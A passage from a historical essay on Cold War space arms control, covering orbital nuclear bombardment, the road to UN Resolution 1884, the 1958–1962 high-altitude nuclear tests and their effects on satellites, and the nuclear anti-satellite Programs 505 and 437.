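Article IV doesn't forbid the reactor, but it bars either country from fortifying its station or turning it into a military base. That ban matters more than it did in 1967 because both programs are interested in the area near the lunar south pole, where some permanently shadowed craters hold water ice and the best sites for solar power are small. A government worried about losing access to the ice or these sites might want to guard its station, which is more plausible than a missile base ever was. No one has yet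 used the treaty's right to visit other parties' stations on the Moon, because there have been none to inspect.

A missile base on the Moon looks no more useful now than it did in 1959, because the flight would still take days and submarines still serve the same purpose. One of Horizon's surveillance proposals has become more relevant. The Army wanted to track distant spacecraft by taking bearings from both the Earth and the Moon, although there were hardly any to track at the time. There is more traffic now, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory has been developing a satellite called Oracle to watch the region between the Earth and the Moon.

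Oracle is legal because the treaty's "peaceful purposes" clause doesn't cover empty space. A military tracking station on the lunar surface would be much harder to defend legally. A research telescope there could do some of the same work, though, and inspectors would struggle to tell the difference, as they do in Antarctica. For most purposes, the armed forces would lose little by keeping their sensors in orbit. Several of the contractors Hartman heard in 1959 had thought the sensors belonged there.

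## Nuclear bombs in orbit compared with missiles on the ground

A bomb in low orbit was a more serious proposal than a missile base on the Moon, because it would pass a few hundred kilometers above its target and could strike in minutes instead of days. Most of the American officials and scientists who examined the idea between 1946 and 1962 still thought it was a worse weapon than an ICBM, in large part because of how satellites move.

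### Hitting a target from orbit

A bomb released from a satellite keeps the satellite's sideways speed of nearly 8 kilometers a second, so the two stay in orbit together. To fall straight down, the bomb would have to cancel all of that speed, which would take a rocket about as powerful as an ICBM. A much smaller rocket can slow the bomb enough for it to sink into the atmosphere, but the bomb then lands thousands of kilometers farther along its path. Braking harder shortens the fall but uses more fuel.

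The bigger problem is the wait for the satellite to pass near its target. A satellite about 280 kilometers up, in an orbit that passes over both poles, circles the Earth in 90 minutes, or 16 times a day. The Earth turns beneath it, so each track over the ground lies 22.5 degrees west of the one before, a gap of about 1,400 kilometers at Moscow's latitude. The satellite crosses that latitude twice per orbit, once going north and once going south, which makes 32 crossings a day spread around a circle 22,500 kilometers long.

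Suppose the bomb can steer up to 500 kilometers to either side of its track, so that it covers a band 1,000 kilometers wide. The number of times a day that Moscow comes within reach is then:

32 × 1,000 ÷ 22,500 ≈ 1.4

An American commander would get a chance to hit Moscow about once every 17 hours. An ICBM kept ready in its silo could arrive roughly half an hour after an order given at any time. To match it, a bomb would have to be within 30 minutes of Moscow when the order came, and one satellite meets that condition for only about 43 minutes a day (1.4 × 30). A day has 1,440 minutes, so the number of satellites needed to keep one bomb on call is:

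1,440 ÷ 43 ≈ 34

This figure is rough. A bomb in an orbit tilted to suit Moscow's latitude would come within reach of the city about four times a day, which would cut the number needed to about a dozen. Requiring a strike within ten minutes instead of thirty would triple either number. A satellite that has passed Moscow can also threaten other places, so a force with many targets would be idle less often. But a government would still have to buy several orbital bombs, and possibly dozens, to match one missile on the ground.

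It would also have to keep replacing the satellites. At 280 kilometers, air drag would bring a satellite down within weeks or months unless it carried fuel to stay up. If each satellite lasted two years, a force of 34 would need 17 launches a year to maintain its size.

In the Pentagon's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), McNamara said that a Soviet ICBM adapted to use part of an orbit would carry only a fraction of its normal payload. He considered the loss of accuracy far more important, and said such a system would never be as accurate as an ICBM built with the same Soviet technology. A bomb left in orbit for months would have the same handicaps. Its position over the ground changes by more than seven kilometers every second, so if its braking rocket fired one second late, the bomb would miss by that much. A large warhead might still destroy a city despite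 an error of this size, but it would not destroy a missile in a hardened silo.

Technicians can test an ICBM, guard it and replace a faulty part, but in 1960 nobody could do any of that for a satellite in orbit. A commander would have to send orders by radio, which an enemy could try to jam or imitate. If the braking rocket failed, the warhead would stay in orbit until the air dragged it down somewhere along its track, possibly in another country. A failed launch could also drop a warhead, which could scatter plutonium or fall into the wrong hands without exploding.

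The advantage of a bomb in orbit was surprise. McNamara said that the target of a warhead in low orbit might not be known until its braking rocket fired, about three minutes before impact. A government planning a surprise attack could also choose when to strike, so the long waits that made orbital bombs poor for retaliation would matter less. But it would need many bombs. The United States had about 40 bomber bases in 1967, and McNamara thought it clear that the Soviets would not put enough warheads in orbit to destroy them all. He added that letting a weapon circle several times would give the defenders more warning and a chance to shoot it down.

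### American assessments from 1946 to 1962

American engineers doubted the value of bombs in orbit before anyone had launched a satellite. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Douglas Aircraft Company noted in a 1946 study that a satellite could be used as a missile by bringing it down on a target, but its engineers expected satellites to be useful mainly for reconnaissance, weather prediction, navigation and communications. In 1949 the RAND Corporation, which began as part of Douglas, held a conference on unconventional weapons. James Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, argued that satellites differed from other weapons because their main purpose was not to destroy things. The participants also noted that the rockets of the day were too weak to put an atomic warhead in orbit.

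In 1955 the National Security Council, which advises the president, considered large guided missiles launched from satellites and judged that they would "always be a poor choice for the purpose". The word "always" mattered because rockets were improving quickly. By 1961 the Soviet Union had launched satellites heavy enough to carry a bomb, which removed the objection about weight but did not shorten the long waits between passes over a target.

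The President's Science Advisory Committee was just as doubtful after Sputnik. In March 1958 it released *Introduction to Outer Space*, a public report, endorsed by Eisenhower, that recommended a cautious pace in space. The committee discussed proposals for satellite bombers, lunar bases and space planes. "Even the more sober of these proposals", it wrote, "do not hold up well on close examination".

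Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles went further that year and barred the Air Force from planning for bombardment satellites. Generals Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, and Donald Putt objected. Quarles told the Air Force that it was "out of line" even to suggest the idea. His reasons were partly diplomatic. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had the Air Force stop calling its military satellite program a "Weapons System" so that other governments would have less reason to protest when American satellites flew over them. Because Quarles wanted other countries to tolerate spy satellites, he had good reason to keep bombs out of the same plans, however well the bombs might have worked.

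The Eisenhower administration still allowed preliminary research, and RAND studied the subject for two years from 1958. Its analyst Robert Buchheim reported to a committee of the House of Representatives on whether bombing from space was feasible. He agreed that dropping a warhead straight down would take far too much propulsion, but wrote that the problem became "an entirely reasonable one" if the warhead could travel several thousand miles on its way down. Controllers on the ground could direct it, or a crew in orbit could steer it by line of sight, even toward a moving target.

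Buchheim's conclusion is compatible with the Science Advisory Committee's, since a weapon can be feasible and still not be worth buying. But it removes one of the easier arguments for codified disinterest, that orbital bombs were impossible in the 1960s. By 1962 American officials were saying publicly that both sides could build them.

In its 1962 estimate of the Soviet space program, the CIA expected orbital weapons to be inferior to ICBMs in accuracy, reaction time, targeting flexibility and vulnerability until the end of the decade. It called their likely near-term military value "minimal". But the analysts thought Moscow might still put up a bombardment satellite for propaganda, and that a developmental system could appear as early as 1965. They were right that a poor weapon might still attract the Soviet government, as Soviet engineers had already begun work on missiles that would use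 part of an orbit.

### The case for orbital bombs

The Air Force kept studying orbital weapons after Quarles's order. Its Ballistic Missile Division in Los Angeles ran a series of studies with titles such as *Strategic Orbital System* and *Earth Satellite Weapon System*. Most are still secret, so historians know little beyond their titles. None of the weapons went beyond paper studies. A long-range planning document from the same period described a future "Earth Military Orbital Space Force" and predicted that people in space would eventually operate offensive weapons there.

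Supporters pointed out that an orbital force would need few people and few ground installations, and that satellites in varied orbits would be hard to find and attack. Frank Bristow of the Los Angeles Times argued that such a force could even reduce the risk of accidental war. A president who knew that some weapons would survive a surprise attack could take time to check whether an alarm was real before ordering a launch. This argument is sound for any force that can survive an attack, but it was less convincing for satellites in low orbit, which follow predictable paths. Polaris submarines also offered the same benefit.

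The objection about cost was harder to answer. Two Air Force engineers, Majors Paul Bartlett and Relf Fenley, admitted that crewed satellite bombers would need far more thrust than bombers or ICBMs and would therefore cost more. They answered that the ancient Egyptians had spent a large share of their national income on the pyramids. Roy Johnson, the director of ARPA, thought it was a mistake to judge the military use of space by existing weapons. He told Congress that a bomb released from a satellite "wouldn't drop", but that twenty years of work might produce a death ray, which a man in orbit would be well placed to control. Neither argument does much to justify putting nuclear bombs in orbit, though Johnson's is a fair reason not to rule out military uses of space forever.

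Thomas Schelling made the strongest argument for bombs in orbit, partly because his claim was modest. He thought they would make a Soviet surprise attack harder to plan, though he did not expect them to replace bombers, submarines or land-based missiles. The attacker would have to destroy nearly everything that could hit back, and each additional kind of force would make that more difficult. A general might find a way to destroy bombers on their airfields and missiles in their silos but still have no good plan for destroying bombs in orbit.

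Schelling also criticized advocates of "space for peace" for treating a ban on bombs in orbit as a test of whether the two governments were serious about disarmament. The advocates argued that if the governments couldn't agree to ban weapons so expensive and difficult, they would never agree on missiles. Schelling compared this to a man who gives up smoking for his health, makes it a test of willpower, and then sticks to his decision even after learning that smoking is good for him. He thought a ban, even if it looked good, would be a mistake if bombs in orbit made war less likely.

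Schelling's argument depends on orbital bombs being better at surviving an attack than at starting one, which is doubtful. McNamara later said that American bombers were highly vulnerable to missiles and relied on warning to escape, and a warhead already in orbit could reach them with very little warning. If both sides had put bombs in orbit, each would have gained a weapon that could retaliate, but also a new reason to fear a surprise attack. Schelling was right that almost nobody had weighed these effects against each other. The United States could also strengthen deterrence more cheaply with more submarines or missile silos, and it was building both in the early 1960s.

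For the Air Force, the most persuasive reason to build an orbital bomb was that the Soviets might be building one. In August 1960 the Soviet Union brought a 10,000-pound spacecraft carrying animals back from orbit, landing it within seven miles of its target. Putt inferred that Moscow could now deliver a nuclear weapon from orbit to anywhere on Earth. Khrushchev encouraged such fears by saying, after the flights of Yuri Gagarin and Gherman Titov in 1961, that the Soviet Union could replace the cosmonauts with "other loads".

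### The decision to accept a ban without inspection

By 1962 both governments had said they favored keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, but only as part of general disarmament, which neither expected soon. According to the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, the American disarmament outline of April 18, 1962, would have banned weapons of mass destruction from orbit in its first stage. To verify the ban, it required inspection of the vehicles and advance notice of every spacecraft or missile launch, with information on its track. Inspection on that scale would have been hard for Moscow to accept and would have exposed American spy satellites.

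That same month Canada's foreign minister, Howard Green, surprised the American negotiators by proposing a separate ban. Kennedy needed a consistent position on space. On May 26 he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), which noted that the talks on disarmament and space raised the question of which uses were legitimate, particularly for reconnaissance satellites. He set up a committee to settle the question. According to a declassified paper from the NRO, the secret agency that ran the spy satellites, the committee's members came from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, NASA, the White House, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the NRO itself.

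The committee first recommended opposing a ban without inspection. Porteous calls this recommendation unanimous, while Buono reports disagreements within the administration. Before accepting it, Kennedy asked whether the members had considered a ban that each side would check with its own intelligence. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, who published a history of the ban in 1980, told him that they had not fully assessed that option. Kennedy ordered them to study it and wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a declaratory ban might be in the American interest if they could get nothing better.

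On September 5, 1962, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced in South Bend, Indiana, that the United States had no plans to put thermonuclear weapons in orbit. The White House had approved his speech, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons*. Gilpatric said there was "no doubt" that either the United States or the Soviet Union could now orbit such weapons, so the administration was choosing not to. He reasoned that an arms race in space "will not contribute to our security", but the choice was conditional, because he warned that the United States would follow if the Soviets armed first.

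The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a separate ban that month. They thought advances might soon make orbital weapons competitive with missiles on land and in submarines, a much more optimistic view than the CIA's. They also predicted that a ban would hamper American military programs in space, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and give the Soviets time to develop an orbital weapon secretly without fear that the United States would overtake them.

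The worry about American programs was vague, since the ban would affect almost none of them, but it was reasonable for officers who expected one restriction to lead to another. The worry about precedent resembled Admiral Burke's objection to demilitarizing Antarctica. That worry was also somewhat awkward, because the Chiefs opposed inspection for the same ban a year later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*.

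Secret Soviet development was the most serious of the Chiefs' concerns. The Soviet Union was a closed society and might well develop a weapon in secret, while Congress and the press would probably notice an American one. But a ban on placing bombs in orbit would not stop the United States from doing research. McNamara claimed in 1967 that the United States could start developing a partial-orbit system at any time and deploy it fairly quickly. If he was right, a Soviet head start would not have lasted long. A head start was also worth less than the Chiefs implied, because the weapon mattered little until it existed in large numbers.

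On October 2, 1962, Kennedy approved a separate measure over their objections. Kaysen recorded the decision and added that the president wanted to be told before anyone proposed the ban at the United Nations or elsewhere. The CIA worried that the Soviets would try to attach a ban on spy satellites.

Adrian Fisher, ACDA's deputy director, proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit to Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin on October 17, the day after Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They demanded in return that the United States give up its overseas bases, as Moscow had in similar terms in the 1950s. Washington would never have given up its bases for a ban on a weapon it considered poor.

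The missile crisis made military officials want what they called "technological insurance" against Soviet weapons in space, and the committee spent the spring of 1963 on contingency plans. The crisis also made arms control seem more urgent. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that he also told Harriman to explore an agreement not to place nuclear weapons in orbit.

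Mexico offered a draft treaty at the United Nations in June. On September 19, after Garthoff told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would not insist on inspection, Gromyko announced that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space "here and now". He no longer asked for the removal of American bases. By then the Soviet government was developing its own spy satellites and had agreed to the test ban, so it had several possible reasons to change its mind.

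ACDA argued for accepting the ban, warning of a "grim game" in space. It said the ban might help to avoid "a new dimension in the arms race" while the two sides tried to control the weapons they already had. It also said the ban would not remove the need for defensive precautions, so the agency's case did not depend on trusting the Soviet promise completely.

### From a promise to Resolution 1884

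At a meeting on October 8, senior officials settled what kind of promise to make. Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement. Rusk planned to tell him that the United States had too many constitutional difficulties to accept one at that time, and Kennedy thought a General Assembly resolution would avoid trouble with Congress. Rusk also worried that signing agreements with Moscow too quickly, while Berlin, Laos and Vietnam remained unresolved, might create an "illusion of progress". He described the resolution as the bottom of a ladder of obligations.

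The Joint Chiefs had hoped to keep the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained why an exception for defensive weapons would be dangerous. Without inspection, the United States could detect a serious violation only by noticing an unusual number of satellites. Legalizing large numbers of nuclear-armed defense satellites would remove this "one check", because many unexplained satellites would no longer be evidence of a violation.

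The officials also discussed how the United States could later withdraw. One draft would have let it reconsider because of "technological advance". Rusk questioned the phrase because it seemed to imply that "when we had developed a system, we would put it up". He preferred to say that the United States would inform the General Assembly if extraordinary events changed its view. According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the conclusions included a public statement that would leave room to withdraw or to raise inspection again later.

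The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 on October 17, 1963, exactly a year after the Soviet refusal. It called on all states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space or help others do so. It was not binding and did not restrict weapons development. A later NRO paper, written to prepare officials for criticism of a planned American military space station, predicted that Moscow would call its possession of orbital rockets "wholly compatible" with the resolution, a claim with good support in the text.

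### How much the United States wanted an orbital bomb

American plans for satellite bombardment never got beyond design. LeMay, Putt and the planners in Los Angeles were interested in orbital weapons but did not control the money. The civilians who made the decision were interested only under certain conditions, which some of them wrote down.

The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s* is the clearest statement of their view. Twenty officials, some from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs, wrote it looking ahead from 1963. They recommended that the United States keep weapons of mass destruction out of space "so long as the USSR refrains from deploying such weapons". They wanted to keep military competition from spreading to a place with "new risks and costs", but acknowledged that the choice might not be theirs. Meanwhile, they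 wrote, the country should continue research on possible weapons and develop them where necessary.

They also allowed for one case in which the United States might deploy first. If it invented an orbital weapon that promised to change the military situation radically in its favor, they wrote, officials should consider deploying it, provided that "no binding international agreement" prohibited this. They did not foresee such a weapon, but the proviso shows that they expected a treaty to settle a question that a declaration would leave open. This supports the view that the United States gave up something, if only a remote possibility, when the resolution was turned into a treaty in 1967.

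The United States mainly wanted to keep Soviet bombs out of orbit, though. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences attributes Kennedy's 1963 initiative to the political problems that Soviet nuclear weapons "perpetually orbiting overhead" would have caused. That would be a good reason to want a ban even if the United States had no use for such bombs itself.

Despite Gilpatric's warning, his colleagues prepared mostly for defense. In August 1963 Kennedy gave top priority to an anti-satellite weapon, Program 437. In November 1967 McNamara announced that the Soviets were probably developing a missile that would travel part of an orbit. He said that the United States had examined such a system years earlier, found no need for it and had "no intention" of changing its mind. The United States had responded with a new kind of radar that could detect objects over the horizon.

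This is an imperfect test of what Washington would have done about bombs that stayed in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty had been in force for less than a month when McNamara spoke, and the Soviet missile was not designed to keep circling. But he rejected an American version because it would not improve the country's offensive forces, and that argument applies even more strongly to a bomb that is out of reach of its target most of the time. American interest was therefore conditional in policy and probably weak in practice. A few Soviet bombs in orbit would most likely have led to more American radars and interceptors, but a hundred crossing the United States every day might have made it politically difficult for any president to respond with defenses alone.

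## Nuclear tests in space and nuclear anti-satellite weapons

No government is known to have put a nuclear bomb in orbit, but the United States and the Soviet Union exploded nuclear weapons in space nine times between August 1958 and October 1962. Lunar bases and American orbital bombs never got past paper studies. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, by contrast, banned nuclear tests in space, which both militaries had conducted within the previous year.

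### What a nuclear explosion does in space

A nuclear bomb releases most of its energy as X-rays. Near the ground, the air within a few meters of the bomb absorbs most of them, and the heated air becomes the fireball and produces the blast. At an altitude of 400 kilometers there is almost no air to heat, so there is no blast. The X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons instead strike every satellite in the explosion's line of sight, as Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites*.

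Electrons behave differently because they carry an electric charge. The bomb's radioactive debris keeps releasing them after the flash, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them. They bounce north and south along the field lines at nearly the speed of light while drifting eastward, and within hours they form a shell around the planet. A satellite that was on the far side of the Earth during the explosion can still run into them for weeks or even years afterwards.

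The gamma rays that head downward cause an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). Gombosi, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Anthropogenic Space Weather*, work through the numbers for a bomb of one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT. Only about 0.3 percent of its energy leaves as gamma rays, but that is still some 4 × 10²⁵ of them. Most travel freely until they meet denser air about 30 kilometers above the ground. If the bomb explodes at 400 kilometers, that air is 370 kilometers (370,000 meters) below it, and the number of gamma rays crossing each square meter there is:

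4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4π × 370,000²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³

These gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules at about 94 percent of the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field turns the electrons sideways, all in the same direction, so for an instant they act like the current in a huge antenna. The electrons almost keep up with the radio waves they give off, so the waves bunch together and the pulse peaks in about ten billionths of a second. In the 1962 tests it reached tens of thousands of volts per meter. A slower pulse follows for up to several minutes as the debris distorts the magnetic field, and it can drive currents through long wires. One bomb 400 kilometers above Oklahoma would expose the entire continental United States to electromagnetic pulse.

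### The nine explosions

The first three tests were part of an attempt to build a missile shield. Just after Sputnik, Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed filling a layer of space with trapped electrons that would disable Soviet missiles as they flew through it. Eisenhower approved a trial in March 1958. That August, a Navy task force of nine ships and more than 4,000 men began Operation Argus in the South Atlantic. The dates, yields and heights below come from Gombosi and colleagues' list of explosions above 100 kilometers.

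| Test | Date | Yield | Height | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus I (US) | August 27, 1958 | 1.7 kilotons | 200 km | Electron shell lasting about three weeks |
| Argus II (US) | August 30, 1958 | 1.7 kilotons | 240 km | Electron shell lasting about three weeks |
| Argus III (US) | September 6, 1958 | 1.7 kilotons | 540 km | Electron shell lasting about a month |
| K-1 and K-2 (USSR) | October 27, 1961 | 1.2 kilotons each | 150 and 300 km | Radio interference |
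| Starfish Prime (US) | July 9, 1962 | 1.4 megatons | 400 km | Radiation belt lasting years; satellites lost |
| Checkmate (US) | October 20, 1962 | 7 kilotons | 147 km | Mainly local radio interference |
| K-3 (USSR) | October 22, 1962 | 300 kilotons | 290 km | Damage to telephone lines and a power plant; more trapped electrons |
| K-4 (USSR) | October 28, 1962 | 300 kilotons | 150 km | More trapped electrons |

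Both countries also tested large weapons at lower altitudes, between about 40 and 100 kilometers. The treaty covers both the atmosphere and space, so nobody had to define the boundary between them.

After Argus, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused all nuclear testing. This declaratory moratorium lasted until Khrushchev ended it in August 1961. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, he did so because he wanted to put pressure on the West and believed that Soviet weapons lagged behind American ones. The Soviet Union then carried out more than thirty tests in three months, two of them in space.

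The Soviet K series was connected to missile defense. Soviet engineers were developing System A, whose interceptors would destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions, and they needed to know whether those explosions would cripple the system's own electronics. The rockets flew from Kapustin Yar toward the missile-defense range at Sary Shagan. According to Futurescience's *Soviet Test 184*, a major aim was to learn how EMP affected the radars there. For K-3 and K-4, crews also launched two ICBMs a few minutes early so they would meet the debris. K-3 damaged some 560 kilometers of overhead telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant. Both tests took place during the Cuban missile crisis, K-4 on the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

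Starfish Prime was roughly 800 times as powerful as an Argus bomb. In Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometers away, crowds watched the night sky turn green, pink and then dark red, and some streetlights went out. Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the outage. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin 1976), a review for the Los Alamos laboratory, mentions only brief failures in one street lighting system on Oahu. Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites a later Sandia laboratory report that put the failures at 1 percent of the lights.

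### How many satellites the tests damaged

Damage in orbit was much worse, but published counts vary. Hoerlin counts three satellites, the same number that went silent within six weeks of Starfish Prime: the American Transit-4B and TRAAC and the British-American Ariel-1. Gombosi and colleagues list eleven that flew through the artificial belts, and attribute the failure of six to radiation damage: those three plus OSO-1, Explorer XV and Telstar-1, the communications satellite that the United States had launched the day after the test. Four more suffered lesser damage or probably did, including the Soviet Kosmos-5. The eleventh, Alouette-1, was unharmed because its designers had allowed for losing 40 percent of its solar power. Six lost and four damaged is a reasonable count, though the Soviet explosions that October and November probably contributed to the later cases.

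Power readings point to trapped electrons as the cause of the damage to the satellites' solar panels, although the Air Force officer Clayton Chun (2000) blames EMP in *Shooting Down a "Star"*. Transit-4B lost 17 percent of its solar power in the nearly eight months before Starfish Prime and another 22 percent in the 20 days after it. A pulse that was over in minutes would not have caused such a steady decline.

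The same readings are evidence against Christofilos's shield. Transit-4B orbited the Earth about 330 times after the explosion before it failed, while a Soviet warhead would have crossed the belt only once. The belt was much better at disabling satellites than at stopping missiles, and it disabled satellites regardless of which country owned them.

### Why both governments were willing to stop

Fallout doesn't explain the ban on tests in space very well, although it was the main public reason for the treaty. The National Security Archive (2003) credits the treaty with easing worldwide anxiety about fallout, but negotiators could have left space out if that had been the only concern. Hoerlin reports that high-altitude explosions caused no prompt fallout. Radioactive tracers from two of the American tests stayed in the stratosphere for about 14 years, and the debris came down thinly over the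 whole globe.

The danger to spacecraft is a better explanation. Christofilos had warned that a man orbiting inside the Argus shell would die in less than three hours, and by 1962 both countries were sending people into orbit. After Starfish Prime, the Pentagon had to postpone the launch of a mapping satellite until the radiation weakened. Both militaries were also coming to depend on spy satellites in low orbits, which gave each a selfish reason to want the other's tests to stop and some reason to stop its own.

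Public opinion had begun to matter before there was a treaty. When the New York Times revealed Argus in March 1959, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell expressed dismay that anyone would interfere with natural processes scientists had not yet investigated. *The Province of All Mankind* notes that Starfish Prime later hurt the American claim to lead in the peaceful uses of space.

Critics can also argue that the two sides stopped because they had learned what they wanted to know. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, American planners meant the 1962 tests to settle whether nuclear explosions could defend against missiles and satellites, and Starfish Prime gave them much of what they had hoped for. This argument is persuasive for satellites but much less so for missile defense, because the American series never sent a missile through the blast zone. American scientists also did not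 yet understand the EMP they had recorded. The physicist Conrad Longmire did not work out why the pulse was so short until 1964, a year after the United States had given up the tests.

### What the ban cost the armed forces

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated August 12, 1963, lists the treaty's military disadvantages. Both sides could still develop an antiballistic missile (ABM), which destroys incoming warheads, but without more atmospheric tests it would have "less desirable characteristics." They could no longer fire their existing weapons under realistic conditions. They also could not learn about some weapons effects that can be studied only through tests in the air, in space or under water.

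The Joint Chiefs of Staff also feared that the ban would freeze a Soviet advantage. In an earlier memorandum to Defense Secretary McNamara, they had written that Moscow knew more about high-altitude effects because its recent tests were more sophisticated. In August they suspected that the Soviets had information the United States lacked about blackout, in which the nuclear explosion of one interceptor disrupts the radar that guides the next.

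They supported the treaty anyway because they thought it might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which would offset the technical losses. They worried most that the West would relax. In return for their support, they wanted vigorous underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, better detection of foreign tests, and the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

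Edward Teller, a pioneer of the hydrogen bomb, told a Senate subcommittee that interference with missile defense was among the most serious objections to the treaty. McNamara replied with a list of what an ABM system needed, such as fast reactions and a way to ignore decoys. According to Time's *Defense*, only two of the six items, the warhead and resistance to blackout, depended on atmospheric testing. McNamara thought underground tests would allow satisfactory progress on the warhead. For blackout, he could promise only that engineers would "design around the remaining uncertainties", an answer Time found lame.

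So the ban hampered a specific weapon, but one that McNamara already doubted. He considered Nike-Zeus, the American ABM of the day, inadequate and not worth deploying, and he wasn't sure its successor would be worth the effort. President Kennedy had said a few weeks earlier that defense against missiles was technically beyond both countries.

McNamara was also fairly confident that the United States would detect cheating. He conceded that the Soviets might hide a test more than 20 million miles from the Earth, but said such a test would take years to prepare and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States was about to launch its first Vela satellites to watch for such explosions, but it had nothing comparable for finding an undetonated warhead in orbit.

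The Senate consented to the test ban on September 24, 1963, by 80 votes to 19 (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963). Four years later, no senator voted against the Outer Space Treaty. The 19 opponents were voting on the whole test ban, not just its application to space, but the contrast suggests that more senators thought the test ban gave something up.

US spending on readiness to resume testing is better evidence. *Nuclear Tests*, a September 1964 report by the New Zealand Press Association, describes a rehearsal planned for that October near Johnston Island in the Pacific, with aircraft and unloaded nuclear weapons. Officials had considered how to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet breach. The 1968 readiness plan still included a series of high-altitude tests and an EMP program. In October 1969 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission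 cut the budget and accepted a slower return to testing.

These plans were for a case in which Moscow broke the treaty, so they don't prove that anyone would have carried out the tests if there had been no treaty. But they show that six years after the last explosion in space, American officials still had questions they wanted to answer with further explosions. The moratorium hints at what might have happened without a treaty. It broke down after less than three years, and within another year both countries were testing in space.

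The treaty may have outlasted the moratorium mainly because it restricted less. The moratorium had stopped all testing, while the treaty let the laboratories continue underground, where the National Security Archive says tests became routine. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls the ban a "bonanza" for the military, arguing that underground testing let it perfect both the ABM and missiles with several separately aimed warheads. That argument is hard to reconcile with Teller's warning. The ban very probably ended a series of tests that would otherwise have resumed at some point, which makes it a real case of restraint, although much of the weapons work moved underground.

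### Programs 505 and 437

The treaty also did little to stop the nuclear anti-satellite weapons that Starfish Prime had inspired. The United States had two such programs under way when it signed, and it kept nuclear-armed missiles ready to attack satellites for years afterwards.

The Army's Program 505 used Nike-Zeus missiles on Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, each with a 400-kiloton warhead. In May 1963 one passed close to a target spacecraft in orbit. According to Chun, McNamara ordered the Army to keep one missile ready from June 27, and the Army declared the system operational on August 1, four days before the three original parties signed the treaty in Moscow. Because the missiles used solid fuel, they could launch almost at once, but they could climb only about 280 kilometers, while Transit-4B had orbited at around 1,000. The system also needed newly built missiles and civilian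 contractors to operate it. In 1964 McNamara told the Army to shut it down in favor of a cheaper Air Force system with a longer reach.

That system, Program 437, used the same Thor rocket, Johnston Island launch site and type of 1.4-megaton warhead as Starfish Prime. The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) gives the system's maximum reach as 1,300 kilometers and its likely kill radius as eight kilometers. The first test launch took place in February 1964, and from June 10 the Air Force kept two nuclear-armed missiles on round-the-clock alert.

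Crews tested the system about ten times without a nuclear explosion by flying missiles past old rocket stages and other debris. In April 1965 a dummy warhead came within about 1.6 kilometers of a dead navigation satellite, well inside the kill radius. The treaty ruled out firing the complete weapon, but this mattered less than usual because Starfish Prime had already shown what the warhead would do.

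Program 437 had practical problems more serious than the treaty. Controllers needed 6 to 12 hours to track a target and calculate an intercept, and the crew then had a five-second launch window. Two missiles could not have stopped a large attack. American radars would not have detected satellites launched in some directions until they were approaching North America. Using the weapon might have convinced Soviet leaders that a nuclear war had begun, and the trapped electrons would have damaged American satellites too.

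The Air Force kept it mainly to counter Soviet bombs in orbit, in case Moscow ignored UN Resolution 1884. President Johnson revealed its existence in September 1964, while campaigning against an opponent who had called him soft on defense.

Chun gives several reasons for the program's retirement, none of which involves a treaty. The Vietnam War drew away money and staff, the supply of Thor rockets ran down, and salt air corroded the equipment. In 1970 the Pentagon ordered the Air Force to close the program, and the notice needed for a launch grew to 30 days. A hurricane wrecked the launch facilities in August 1972, and the program formally ended in April 1975. The command that ran it had asked for a non-nuclear replacement in 1967, but Air Force headquarters refused.

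### Why these weapons were legal, and whether the ban still holds

Under the wording of the 1963 treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, a government may build a nuclear anti-satellite missile, keep it on alert at a launch site and practice with dummy warheads. It would violate the 1963 treaty if it exploded the warhead in a test, and the orbital clause of the Outer Space Treaty if it left the weapon in orbit. Program 437 complied with the orbital clause because its warhead would have flown up from the ground and exploded near its target within minutes, without entering orbit. The United States evidently saw no conflict, since it joined the Outer Space Treaty while Program 437 was on alert.

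Kennedy assured senators that the test ban would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* points out that the 1967 treaty requires states to use space in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter. An unprovoked attack on another country's satellite would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

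The ban on nuclear tests in space still holds in 2026, and the last known explosion there was K-4 in October 1962. The treaty may not be the only reason. France and China did not join it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, yet neither detonated a weapon in space. They may have had less use for the results, but their example shows that a state could refrain from testing in space without having promised to.

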